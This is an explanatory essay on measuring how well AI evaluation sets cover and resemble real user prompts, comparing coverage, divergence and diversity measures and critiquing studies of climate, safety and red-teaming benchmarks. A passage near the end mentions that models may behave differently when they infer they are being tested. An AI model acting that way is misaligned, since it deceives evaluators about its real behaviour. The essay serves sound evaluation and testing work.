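Measured coverage also depends on the rule for assigning a test to a region. Klearman and colleagues report 182 NFCorpus clusters without queries in one place and 42 in another. Both counts imply a total of about 371 clusters, so the clusters are probably the same. The counts probably differ because one assigned queries by their terms and the other by the documents that answer them. A team testing a chat assistant has a similar choice between embedding a test prompt directly and embedding a summary of it.

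When Pal and colleagues divided 1,533 stretches of motion data into finer states, the share in poorly sampled states rose at each step. They started with activity alone (14 states), then added the sensor's tilt (44 states) and the intensity of movement (78 states). In a separate sensor dataset with still finer states, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five samples, and they found the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence of a general property of deployed systems, but it is weak evidence because the analyst chose how finely to divide both datasets, and 275 admissions spread over detailed diagnosis codes will leave most codes with very few cases.

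A sensible report would give coverage for several values of K and m. As a precedent, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted prompts from the model-comparison site LMArena into categories, repeated the analysis at six values of K and reported 86% agreement on which prompts fell in the categories of interest.

### Distance to the nearest test

Coverage by region doesn't measure how close a prompt is to the tests in its region. A more direct measure finds the nearest test for each prompt in a sample of traffic. Let d(x) be the smallest cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between e(x) and the embedding of any test. A team can summarise these distances in two ways:

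- average closeness = 1 − the mean of d(x) over the sample
- coverage within radius r = the share of sampled prompts with d(x) ≤ r

If the only test is the question about an adult's ibuprofen limit, the distances for the three invented prompts from the first section are 0 for that question, 0.04 for the toddler's dose and 1 for the birthday poem. Their mean is about 0.35, so average closeness is 65%. With a radius of 0.1, two of the three prompts, or 67%, count as covered.

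Average closeness can hide gaps. It is 82% if every prompt is 0.18 from its nearest test, but also if nine prompts in ten are at 0.1 and the tenth is at 0.9, which leaves a tenth of traffic with no similar test. Coverage within a radius r reveals this gap, but the analyst has to choose r, and the result depends on that choice much as coverage by region depends on K. A radius chosen for one encoder may also be too wide or too narrow for another.

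Both measures let a single test cover any number of prompts. Using the m-th nearest test instead of the nearest fixes this, because a prompt then counts as covered only if at least m tests lie within the radius. But the prompt about the toddler's dose can still count as covered when all the nearby tests are about adults.

### A procedure for systems that answer from documents

The most fully described procedure of this kind comes from *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, by Broestl and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group. It compares the test questions with the documents that the system answers from, so it needs no traffic:

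1. Split the documents into chunks, of 500 tokens each in their trials.
2. Embed the chunks and the test questions with the same encoder.
3. Group the chunks with k-means.
4. Remove questions that look irrelevant. The local outlier factor, an older method for finding anomalies, flags a question if the embeddings around it are much sparser than those around its neighbours.
5. Find the cosine distance from each chunk to the nearest remaining question.
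6. Average the distances and subtract the result from 1.
7. List the clusters that score below 0.7, and ask a language model to name their themes and suggest new questions.

Step 6 gives what they call basic coverage, which is average closeness with chunks in place of prompts. They also define a weighted coverage, meant to put more emphasis on clusters with more content, but it always equals basic coverage. It weights each cluster's average closeness by the cluster's share of the chunks. A cluster's average distance multiplied by its number of chunks is the sum of the distances in it, so adding up the clusters gives back the overall average.

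A third score does depend on the clusters. A question covers a cluster only if it lies within a chosen distance of the cluster's centre, and clusters that no question covers score zero. Broestl and colleagues found useful distance limits from 0.15 to 0.8, a wide range for a setting that determines which clusters count as covered.

They tried the method on a real product's documentation, using 415 chunks and 31 test questions. Basic coverage was 69.4%, and four of the five clusters had gaps. Coverage rose to 77.6% after a language model wrote more questions on the missing themes. Adding a question can't increase the distance from a chunk to its nearest question, so no relevant addition could have lowered the score. The trial didn't establish whether the new questions exposed any faults in the product. One question suggested for a poorly covered cluster on data privacy was "What are some privacy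 best practices?", which is close to the subject but probably too general to catch a wrong answer about how long the product stores personal data.

A second trial mixed an index fund's prospectus with an unrelated document about birds and used five questions about the fund. The two clusters about the fund scored 86.5% and 87.4%, and the bird cluster scored 43.2%. The overall score was 66.5%, which implies that nearly half the chunks were about birds. The cluster scores correctly identified the unrelated document, but the overall score alone couldn't have shown whether the team needed to add questions or remove documents.

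Broestl and colleagues say that their scores are only for comparing test sets and that a score of 100% would be undesirable, because the questions would then just match the text of the documents. Using documents in place of traffic is a larger limitation for claims about use, since a long chapter that nobody asks about counts for more than a short refund policy that half the users ask about. A team with logs can avoid this by using prompts sampled from them instead of document chunks. It should then be careful with step 4, because a test based on a rare but real request may look like an outlier.

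### Comparing the two histograms

The region counts also form two histograms, one for traffic and one for tests. In the four-region example, the traffic shares are 50, 30, 15 and 5%, and the test shares, q_k, are 60, 30, 10 and 0%. A divergence summarizes the difference between the two histograms as one number.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from tests to traffic is the sum of w_k log(w_k/q_k) over all regions. It is infinite here, because C_4 has traffic but no tests. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each histogram with their average, a_k = (w_k + q_k)/2:

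JS = ½ Σ w_k log₂(w_k/a_k) + ½ Σ q_k log₂(q_k/a_k),

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The result is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they have no region in common. In the example it is 0.032.

The divergence measures how closely the test set resembles the traffic, and this can conflict with coverage. If the team instead puts 250 tests in each region, coverage rises to 100%, but the divergence roughly triples to 0.094 because the tests now overrepresent rare prompts. Extra tests in a rare region do no harm if the team weights its results by traffic share. A low divergence matters mainly when a team wants to use the unweighted test score to estimate performance on traffic.

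Jensen–Shannon divergence also depends on K. Splitting C_1 into the same ten cells raises it from 0.032 to 0.165. Sampling also produces some divergence by chance. With 100 regions of equal traffic share, two random samples of 1,000 prompts from the *same* traffic would have a divergence of about 0.036 on average, slightly more than the 0.032 between the tests and traffic in the example. A measured divergence should therefore be compared with the divergence between two samples of real traffic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) provides such a baseline for its comparison of simulated and real users by matching each WildChat conversation with a similar one from a different user.

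An earlier measure, *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), extends the same idea to compare machine-written text with human text. It embeds samples of both, clusters them together with k-means and builds a histogram for each. It then compares each histogram with a series of mixtures of the two, from nearly all human text to nearly all machine text, whereas Jensen–Shannon uses only the equal mixture. This separates two kinds of error. One KL divergence is large when the machine produces text that people rarely write, and the other is large when people write text that the machine doesn't produce. For tests and traffic, the errors would be tests that resemble no traffic and traffic that resembles no test. MAUVE rescales the errors so that higher values are better, plots one against the other across the mixtures, and takes the area under the curve, which is 1 when the distributions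 match.

Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of clustering. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL* that the MAUVE score for one fixed model and dataset changed with both the sample size and the number of clusters. With the usual one cluster per ten samples, the score had not stabilized at 5,000 samples. Both findings can be true if model rankings are more stable than the scores. A coverage claim would rely on the score itself, so the second finding is more relevant.

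### Measures that need no regions

Some measures compare the embeddings of tests and traffic without dividing them into regions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a function s(x, y) that scores how similar two prompts are and combines three averages:

MMD² = average s between traffic prompts + average s between tests − 2 × average s between a traffic prompt and a test.

If tests and traffic come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The result grows when prompts resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found when it compared benchmarks of harmful prompts with real queries.

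The choice of s determines which differences MMD can detect. Suppose the traffic embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the test embeddings are (0, 1) and (0, −1). With cosine similarity as s, MMD compares only the average embeddings. Both averages are (0, 0), so MMD is zero although no test is near any prompt. A common alternative is the Gaussian function exp(−distance²/2σ²). The analyst does not have to choose K but does have to choose σ, which sets how far apart two prompts can be and still count as similar. In this example, MMD² is 0.40 with σ = 1 and 0.0001 with σ = 10.

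Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of embeddings would have to move to become the other, and it doesn't require choosing a σ. For two samples of equal size, it pairs each traffic prompt with a different test so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then takes the square root of that average. In the example above, every possible pair has a squared distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is √2, or about 1.41.

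Finding the best pairing is slow for large samples. The *sliced* version projects all the embeddings onto a random line, where sorting both samples gives the best pairing. It repeats this for many lines and averages the squared results. Kornhardt and colleagues build a measure for generated text from a double form of this method and report stable estimates from samples.

MMD and Wasserstein distance are useful for comparing two candidate test sets against the same traffic, but they have drawbacks as the basis for a claim about coverage. A team can explain "5% of traffic has no tests", but few readers could judge whether a Wasserstein distance of 0.4 is acceptable. Both measures also penalise deliberate oversampling of rare prompts. And the team can't tell from a single number which tests to write next, though the pairs with the largest distances are a good place to start looking.

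### Prompts unlike any yet seen

All the measures so far describe traffic by a sample, which will miss some rare kinds of prompt. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s estimates how much of the distribution a sample has missed. If a team samples n prompts and f_1 regions contain exactly one of them, the Good–Turing estimate is

share of traffic in regions not yet seen ≈ f_1/n.

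To see why, we can remove one prompt from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. Its region is new only if no other sampled prompt falls there, which is true of exactly f_1 of the n prompts. If a team samples 10,000 prompts and 300 regions contain just one, about 3% of future prompts will fall in regions that the sample missed. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 prompts, this gives a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

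The estimate also works when a region needs more than one sampled prompt to count as covered. *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of coverage probabilities and distinct counts from sketched data* (2022) describes the general problem of estimating the total probability of types that a sample contains exactly r times. The Good–Turing estimate is (r + 1)f_{r+1}/n, where f_{r+1} is the number of regions with r + 1 sampled prompts. If 200 regions in the example contain exactly two prompts each, adding the estimates for r = 0 and r = 1 gives the share of traffic in regions with fewer than two sampled prompts, which is about (300 + 2 × 200)/10,000 = 7%.

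Using the sample frequencies as traffic shares would give 3% instead of 7%, and 0% for regions that don't appear in the sample. Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method but calculate their results from these frequencies, so their figures leave out the unseen states.

The Good–Turing estimate requires random draws from traffic, so a team can apply it to its logs or to a test set sampled at random from them. If people wrote the tests, f_1/n reflects the writers' habits and doesn't estimate the share of traffic left untested.

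Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, use a related estimate to choose the worked examples in a language model's prompt. They embed a pool of candidate examples, group them and estimate how many new groups would appear if they drew more examples from the same pool. For a further sample *a* times the size of the first, the classical estimate is a·f_1 − a²·f_2 + a³·f_3 − …, where f_k is the number of groups with k members. This estimate can be very unstable. Suppose that a set of ten examples has seven groups with one member and one group with three. With a = 5, the formula predicts 35 + 125 = 160 new groups from 50 draws, which is impossible. The method therefore shrinks the higher terms and ignores groups with more than 20 members.

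Adding this estimate to existing selection methods mostly raised accuracy or left it unchanged. The largest gain on sorting users' requests by intent was from 60.9% to 67.1%. These results support using the estimate to select examples, but they only indirectly support the predicted numbers of groups. Good–Turing also requires random draws, and the selected sets are not random. A team that wants to describe its coverage needs to know the unseen groups' share of traffic, not just their number, because a hundred new groups could together make up 0.1% of traffic or 10%.

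The results also depend on how the analyst treats isolated points. Xin and colleagues use DBSCAN, a density-based method that, like HDBSCAN, leaves some points unassigned. In one part of their description they count each of these points as its own group, and in another they leave them out of the count. Since f_1 is the number of groups with a single member, this choice can change the estimate greatly.

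With k-means the problem is more basic. Every new prompt joins an existing region, so f_1/n estimates the probability of something that can't happen. The lasagne request from the first section was about 3.2 from the centre of the birthday poems, while each ibuprofen question was only 0.7 from its own centre. If the team treats any prompt more than 2 from every centre as new, the lasagne request counts as unseen.

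With such a limit, the team can also skip the regions and check whether each sampled prompt has another sampled prompt within the limit. By the same reasoning as Good–Turing, the share of prompts with no such neighbour estimates the chance that the next prompt will be unlike anything in the sample. This estimate depends on the limit, since a very small one makes nearly every prompt new and a very large one makes none new. A team could set the limit by showing people pairs of prompts at various distances and asking at what point a test of one stops being informative about the other. It should publish the limit along with K and the minimum.

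## What comparisons of test sets with real prompts have found

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared the 3,083 questions in ClimaQA, a climate change benchmark, with 6,070 questions from real users. Language models had generated the benchmark's graduate-level questions from textbooks. About half of the users' questions came from ClimateQ&A, a specialised chatbot for the French public, and the rest were opening messages about the climate from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

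Liu and colleagues assigned the questions to 25 topics instead of clustering them. They drew up the list of topics partly with a language model and partly by hand, then had a model give each question up to three topics in order of relevance. If a question has three topics, the first gets a weight of 3/6, the second 2/6 and the third 1/6. The model also labelled what the user wanted, such as a fact or advice, and what form of answer they expected.

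Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of users' questions. To match users' topics, the makers would have to replace about 63% of the benchmark with questions on other subjects, such as climate policy and the energy transition, which it barely covers. Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of the benchmark, roughly 40 points more than its share among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users also tended to need paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark's questions mostly require a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options.

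When Liu and colleagues compared only the questions on atmospheric science, the test questions still differed from real prompts in intent and form. A team that grouped its traffic by topic and wrote many tests for each group could therefore cover every topic and still never test whether the model gives good advice.

The three sources of user questions had very similar topic shares, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, so the result probably doesn't depend on one group of users. But the study covers only one subject and one family of benchmark questions, and ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level science. The mismatch matters mainly when someone cites a ClimaQA score as evidence that a model answers the public's questions well.

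Liu and colleagues suggest drawing new benchmark questions from the latest full set of reports by the UN's climate panel, whose topic shares had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with the three sets of user questions. This would correct the benchmark's topics, but its makers would still have to match intent and form separately, since scientific reports don't contain users' questions, such as whether to buy a heat pump.

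### Concepts inside the model

The ibuprofen example in the first section showed that a text encoder can place two prompts close together even though the tested model handles them differently. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with the tested model's own activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text, instead of a separate encoder.

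They rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to reconstruct the activations at one layer of the model from a large dictionary of features. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as cooking times in recipes. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly, then names the feature.

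The coverage score for a concept takes three steps:

1. For each benchmark item, average the concept's activation over the tokens, so that long items don't count for more.
2. Add up these averages over the whole benchmark.
3. Divide the total by the mean total for all concepts in the dictionary.

If a dictionary had three concepts with totals of 6, 3 and 0, the mean would be 3 and the scores would be 2, 1 and 0. A score of 1 is average for that benchmark, and a score near 0 means the concept is missing.

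Bohacek and colleagues applied this to ten common benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The best-covered concepts included English Premier League football. They found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing from all ten benchmarks. These included regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. In separate tests, they found little on compilers or computer security in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. This makes sense because none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool.

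Like the climate study, this one found gaps in what the assistant has to do as well as in subject matter. However, some concepts may be missing because of the tests' format. An exam question rarely contains text in which an assistant asks for clarification, even if a good answer would require it to ask.

The coverage scores are fairly stable when some test items are removed. Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the items, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.025. With an autoencoder from a different model, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts. They also warn that the method can't detect concepts the model doesn't represent at all, and the model may perform worst on those.

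The main results don't use any chat traffic. Every concept in the dictionary counts equally, so the 314 missing concepts could matter to many users or to almost none. All but one of the benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but this is less worrying because a language model judged only 5% to 35% of the concepts relevant to any given benchmark. A team with logs could compute the same scores for its traffic and look for concepts that are common there but rare in the tests. It couldn't use the concepts as regions in the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K, because a single prompt activates many of them.

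### Safety benchmarks compared with each other

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, clustered the prompts from five safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, GretelAI and AILuminate. They included no prompts from ordinary users, so the results concern how the datasets differ from each other.

They embedded the prompts and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps similar points close together. They then applied k-means to the reduced embeddings and settled on six groups, including hate, self-harm, weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The datasets covered these groups unevenly, with GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

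The six groups had a silhouette score of 0.472, which means a prompt was roughly half as far from the other prompts in its group as from those in the nearest other group. The groups were much better separated than the general prompt collections Zhang and colleagues studied, which scored 0.03. However, the procedure favoured a high score, because Bennion and colleagues tried several combinations of encoder, map and distance measure and kept the fastest of those with the best scores. They also acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances, so the gaps on the map may be wider than those between the original embeddings.

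The evidence is weak for their conclusion that safety prompts "naturally" fall into six categories. A second method for choosing the number of groups favoured five. GPT-4 named the groups using the harm categories of AEGIS, one of the five datasets, and never used the label "Other", although the instructions allowed it. If a group contained a kind of harm that AEGIS doesn't list, GPT-4 would have given it the name of a listed one.

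Prompt length may also explain part of the unevenness. GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two datasets that Bennion and colleagues single out for their concentration on one kind of harm, have median prompt lengths of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. An encoder could be grouping their prompts partly because they are long and detailed. Since the study gave all five datasets equal weight, a group's size on the map doesn't show how often users send such prompts.

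### Red-teaming and the failures that users flagged

An older study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), did include real conversations. In this Google DeepMind project, 225 people tried to make a chat model break its content rules, a practice called red-teaming. Each participant received generated instructions that specified, among other things, which rule to attack and how aggressively. The model dates from January 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about current systems, but the map of the dialogues is still a useful example.

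Weidinger and colleagues put up to 4,000 dialogues from each of four sets on one map. The sets were STAR, an earlier red-teaming set from Anthropic, another from an event at the DEF CON hacking convention, and real dialogues that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. They divided the map into 20 clusters, a number fixed in advance, and named the clusters by hand.

Dialogues about advice and recommendations made up 30% of those that users flagged (954 of 3,165) but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. Another 13% of the flagged dialogues were in a cluster on image analysis and software, which contained no STAR dialogues, one of Anthropic's and eleven from DEF CON. The coverage formula from the previous section, applied to these counts with the flagged dialogues as traffic, gives the following:

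| Red-teaming set | Coverage with at least 1 dialogue per cluster | Coverage with at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 81% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 35% |
| DEF CON | 100% | 40% |

Two of the three sets appear to cover everything users complained about if the minimum is one dialogue, but all three cover less than half if the minimum is 100. STAR's figure is lowest partly because its instructions directed many of the attacks at racism and gender stereotypes.

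The map also exaggerates some differences. Red-teamers couldn't upload documents, which probably helps explain why they produced so little in the image and software cluster. Weidinger and colleagues embedded whole dialogues, including the replies, and note that differences in the models' style may have affected the positions. In the main text they describe STAR as less clustered than the other red-teaming sets, but in the caption they describe its clustering as similar. They are clear, though, that none of these sets fully overlaps with the failures that users flagged.

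### Harmful requests and ordinary queries

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur compares two popular safety benchmarks with a sample of ordinary traffic. AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The traffic is a random sample of 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without duplicates. Kaur represented the prompts in two ways, with a sentence encoder and with weighted counts of words and word pairs:

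| Average similarity | Word counts | Sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to users' queries. This result held in two very different representations, so the quirks of one encoder are unlikely to have produced it.

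But Kaur's results don't show that the benchmark prompts are unrealistic, because any test set that concentrates on one subject will produce the same pattern, even if its prompts closely match what users write. Suppose a test set consists entirely of real user prompts on one topic, which makes up 5% of traffic. If prompts on the same topic have an average similarity of 0.19 and prompts on different topics 0.05, the test set's average similarity to traffic is 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.057. Kaur found almost exactly this pattern.

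Kaur also measured sliced Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy between the sets. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart and 0.014 to 0.020 from the user queries, so they are about as far from each other as from the user queries. This fits poorly with the conclusion that the two benchmarks sample a "narrow, partially redundant" region. Kaur also gives no baseline, such as the distance between two random halves of the LMSYS sample, so it is hard to judge whether 0.014 is a large distance.

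Kaur says the comparison shows only that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. Because LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary conversations, the comparison can't show whether real attacks are close to AdvBench or far from it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) concludes that neither benchmark faithfully represents real attacks, because both rely too heavily on words with obviously sinister connotations. Kaur's result comes from one single-author preprint from a security company's laboratory, most of which is about how many tests a clean result requires. The direction of the finding is easy to believe, but the exact figures need replication.

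### Should an adversarial test set resemble ordinary traffic?

There is a good case that an adversarial test set shouldn't match the distribution of real prompts. Testers write adversarial prompts to find failures that ordinary use rarely triggers. Yu and colleagues give a rate of 5 in 10,000 for self-harm queries in WildChat. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none, and a team would need about 200,000 prompts to collect a hundred. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to what attackers will do, because someone who finds a wording that works can send it ten thousand times the next day or post it on a forum.

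Kaur points out that a perfect result on prompts from the test distribution Q places no limit on the failure rate under traffic P unless something links the two, which is a reason to make test prompts resemble real ones. The model could fail on a kind of prompt that makes up most of the traffic but hardly appears in the tests. The flagged dialogues in the STAR study are evidence that this can happen in practice, since the largest group of complaints concerned ordinary advice, which the red-teamers had barely tested.

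Kaur notes that models may behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. This is also a reason to word test prompts as users would, even when the content is rare. Wording that no user would choose could reveal the test, and a good result would then be weak evidence about real requests.

A test set can satisfy both sides if the team separates how often a kind of prompt appears from what those prompts are like. Weighting the results by traffic share corrects for the frequencies, but the tests within each region should still resemble the prompts that people send there. AdvBench, for example, should resemble the harmful requests that a deployed model receives, but it doesn't need to resemble harmless ones such as recipe requests.

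The same weighting makes rare harms count for almost nothing in the total, so the team also has to account for severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

The larger obstacle is that to check whether adversarial prompts resemble real attacks, testers need a collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. AI companies presumably have many real attacks in their logs and could make the comparison privately. A team without such logs can report how its model did on the attacks it tried, but it can't reliably infer from that result a failure rate for attacks in general.

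## Measuring the diversity of an evaluation set

Diversity depends only on how much the tests in a set differ from one another, whereas coverage compares the set with traffic. A set can therefore have high diversity and low coverage, or the reverse. Suppose 95% of an assistant's users want help with emails, and the team tests it with one question on each of 1,000 encyclopedia topics. The set is very diverse, but it covers at most 5% of traffic because none of the questions is about emails. A set of 1,000 real email requests would be far less diverse but could cover the other 95%.

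Mironov and Prokhorenkova's *Measuring Diversity* (2024) uses the two words interchangeably. In one of its examples, software that proposes new molecules should explore the whole space of valid answers. A team testing a chat assistant has to distinguish between the two words because users' prompts don't fill the space of possible prompts evenly.

Diversity is worth measuring because a varied set contains fewer near-duplicates and is more likely to reveal an unexpected fault. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety (how many kinds of item a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). A set with 20 questions on each of ten topics has the same variety and balance whether the topics are branches of algebra or ten unrelated subjects, but the algebra set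 has much less disparity.

### Mean pairwise distance

The most common measure is the average distance between two tests. If d_ij is the cosine distance between tests i and j, then for n tests

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × (the sum of d_ij over all pairs).

The three invented prompts from the first section are 0.04, 0.72 and 1 apart, so their mean pairwise distance is 0.59.

A few outliers can raise the mean pairwise distance a lot. Suppose ten algebra questions are all 0.1 apart. Replacing one with a request for a birthday poem at distance 1 from the rest raises the mean from 0.1 to 0.28, because nine of the 45 pairs now have a distance of 1. Ten questions that are all 0.2 apart would have a lower mean, 0.2, even though they are more spread out than the nine remaining algebra questions. In a large set, outliers that make up 5% of the tests appear in about 10% of the pairs.

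Choosing test prompts to maximise the average distance between them can produce duplicates. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a unit square. Putting four points in each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading them evenly gives 0.71. The higher-scoring arrangement corresponds to a test set of four distinct prompts, each appearing four times.

The average distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour detects copies. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses it to check pools of machine-written ideas for repetition. But this measure can give a less diverse set a higher score. A set of eight different prompts that each appear twice scores zero, which is lower than the score for fifteen copies of one prompt plus a single different prompt.

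### Entropy over regions

A team that already has regions can measure how evenly the tests divide among them. With q_k as the share of tests in region C_k, the entropy is

H = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + … + q_K log q_K),

where an empty region counts as zero. H is 0 when all the tests fall in one region and log K when every region has the same number. Ibrahim and colleagues divide it by log K, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Taking exp(H) instead gives an effective number of regions, meaning the number of equally filled regions that would have the same entropy.

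In the coverage example with four regions, the test shares were 60, 30, 10 and 0%. Their entropy is 0.90 (using natural logarithms), which is 65% of the maximum and equivalent to 2.5 equally filled regions. When the team splits C_1 into ten cells, its 600 tests fall evenly into six of them, and the entropy rises to 1.97, which is 77% of the new maximum and equivalent to 7.2 equally filled regions. The split makes the set look more diverse even though it lowers coverage from 95% to 75%.

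Splitting a region never lowers H, but it can lower H / log K. If all 600 tests in C_1 had fallen in a single one of the ten cells, H would have stayed at 0.90 and H / log K would have dropped from 65% to 35%. If K is so large that every test has its own region, any two sets of the same size have the same entropy. Two sets should be compared by entropy only if both use the same regions.

Entropy also ignores disparity, since it doesn't use the distances between regions.

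### The Vendi score

The measure that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced needs no regions. It starts from a matrix S that holds the similarity of every pair of tests, with 1s on the diagonal because each test is identical to itself. The next step is to divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues of the result, λ_1 to λ_n. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks some vector without turning it off its line. For a suitable similarity function, such as cosine similarity, the eigenvalues here are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

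Vendi score = exp(−(λ_1 log λ_1 + … + λ_n log λ_n)),

where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing.

If four prompts form two pairs of identical prompts, with no similarity between the pairs, the rows of S are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying S/4 by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), which is half the original, so ½ is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue ½, while (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have eigenvalue 0. The score is exp(−(½ log ½ + ½ log ½)) = exp(log 2) = 2, the same as for two completely different prompts.

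If all four prompts are completely dissimilar, S has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Multiplying any vector by S/4 then shrinks it to a quarter of its length, so all four eigenvalues are ¼ and the score is exp(log 4) = 4. Four identical prompts score 1. The three invented prompts, whose cosine similarities are 0.96, 0.28 and 0, have eigenvalues of ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and a score of 1.89.

Entropy over regions is a special case of the Vendi score. If the similarity function gives 1 to two tests in the same region and 0 to any other pair, the non-zero eigenvalues are the test shares q_k, and the Vendi score equals the effective number of regions. If the function also gives values between 0 and 1, the score reflects how far apart the kinds of prompt are.

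The score depends heavily on that function. For the two ibuprofen questions alone, it can be anywhere from almost 1 to 2:

| Similarity function | Similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian function of distance, σ = 10 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Gaussian function of distance, σ = 1 | 0.37 | 1.87 |
| 1 if the same fact answers both questions, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

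Friedman and Dieng present this freedom as a strength because users can specify the kind of diversity they care about. The last row is probably closest to what a tester wants, but a person has to judge which prompts need the same fact, whereas a computer can calculate cosine similarities in seconds. Readers need to know the similarity function to interpret the score.

Cosine similarity also limits the score. The number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of entries in an embedding, so with Clio's encoder even 10,000 very different tests would score at most 768. Another problem is that two prompts whose embeddings point in exactly opposite directions score 1, as if they were duplicates, because both lie on the same line. In a milder example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Strongly negative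 similarities are probably uncommon among real prompts, so this problem may seldom matter.

They propose three requirements for any diversity measure. Increasing the distance between two items should raise the score, replacing a duplicate with a different item should also raise it, and the score shouldn't jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are too slow to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure for points in Euclidean space and assesses it against the same requirements.

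Su and colleagues compared 21 diversity measures. They built series of five datasets with 10,000 items each, in which only one component of diversity (variety, balance or disparity) increased, and checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure was Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a graph. Its average rank correlation with the right order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both on every component, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

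The choice of encoder affected these results. Mean pairwise distance tracked balance poorly with the main encoder but well with another. The comparison also used single sentences instead of prompts, and about 18% of the sentences weren't about their assigned topic, so the measures could rank differently on a test set.

### Drawing equally from each region

The simplest way to build a diverse set is to take the same number of prompts from every region. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, did this with a pipeline called BenchBuilder, which produced the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto:

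1. Collect 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and remove duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts that aren't in English.
2. Embed the prompts, reduce the embeddings with UMAP and group them with HDBSCAN, which gave 4,000 topics.
3. Ask GPT-4-Turbo how many of seven qualities each prompt has, such as specificity or a need for expert knowledge.
4. Discard prompts with fewer than six of the qualities and topics that average fewer than five.
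5. Pick 250 of the remaining topics at random, from a little over 500, and draw two prompts from each.

A topic with 3,000 prompts therefore counts no more than a topic with 30.

Li and colleagues also ran the pipeline on WildChat and compared the result with 250 random WildChat prompts. The new benchmark's ranking of models correlated at 0.92 with human preferences, against 0.46 for the random prompts. It also separated 87% of model pairs with confidence, against 76%. These large gains don't show that drawing evenly from topics helps, because the pipeline also removed easy and vague prompts, such as "hi", which could explain the whole difference. A comparison with random prompts that had passed the same quality filter would have shown whether drawing evenly from topics helps.

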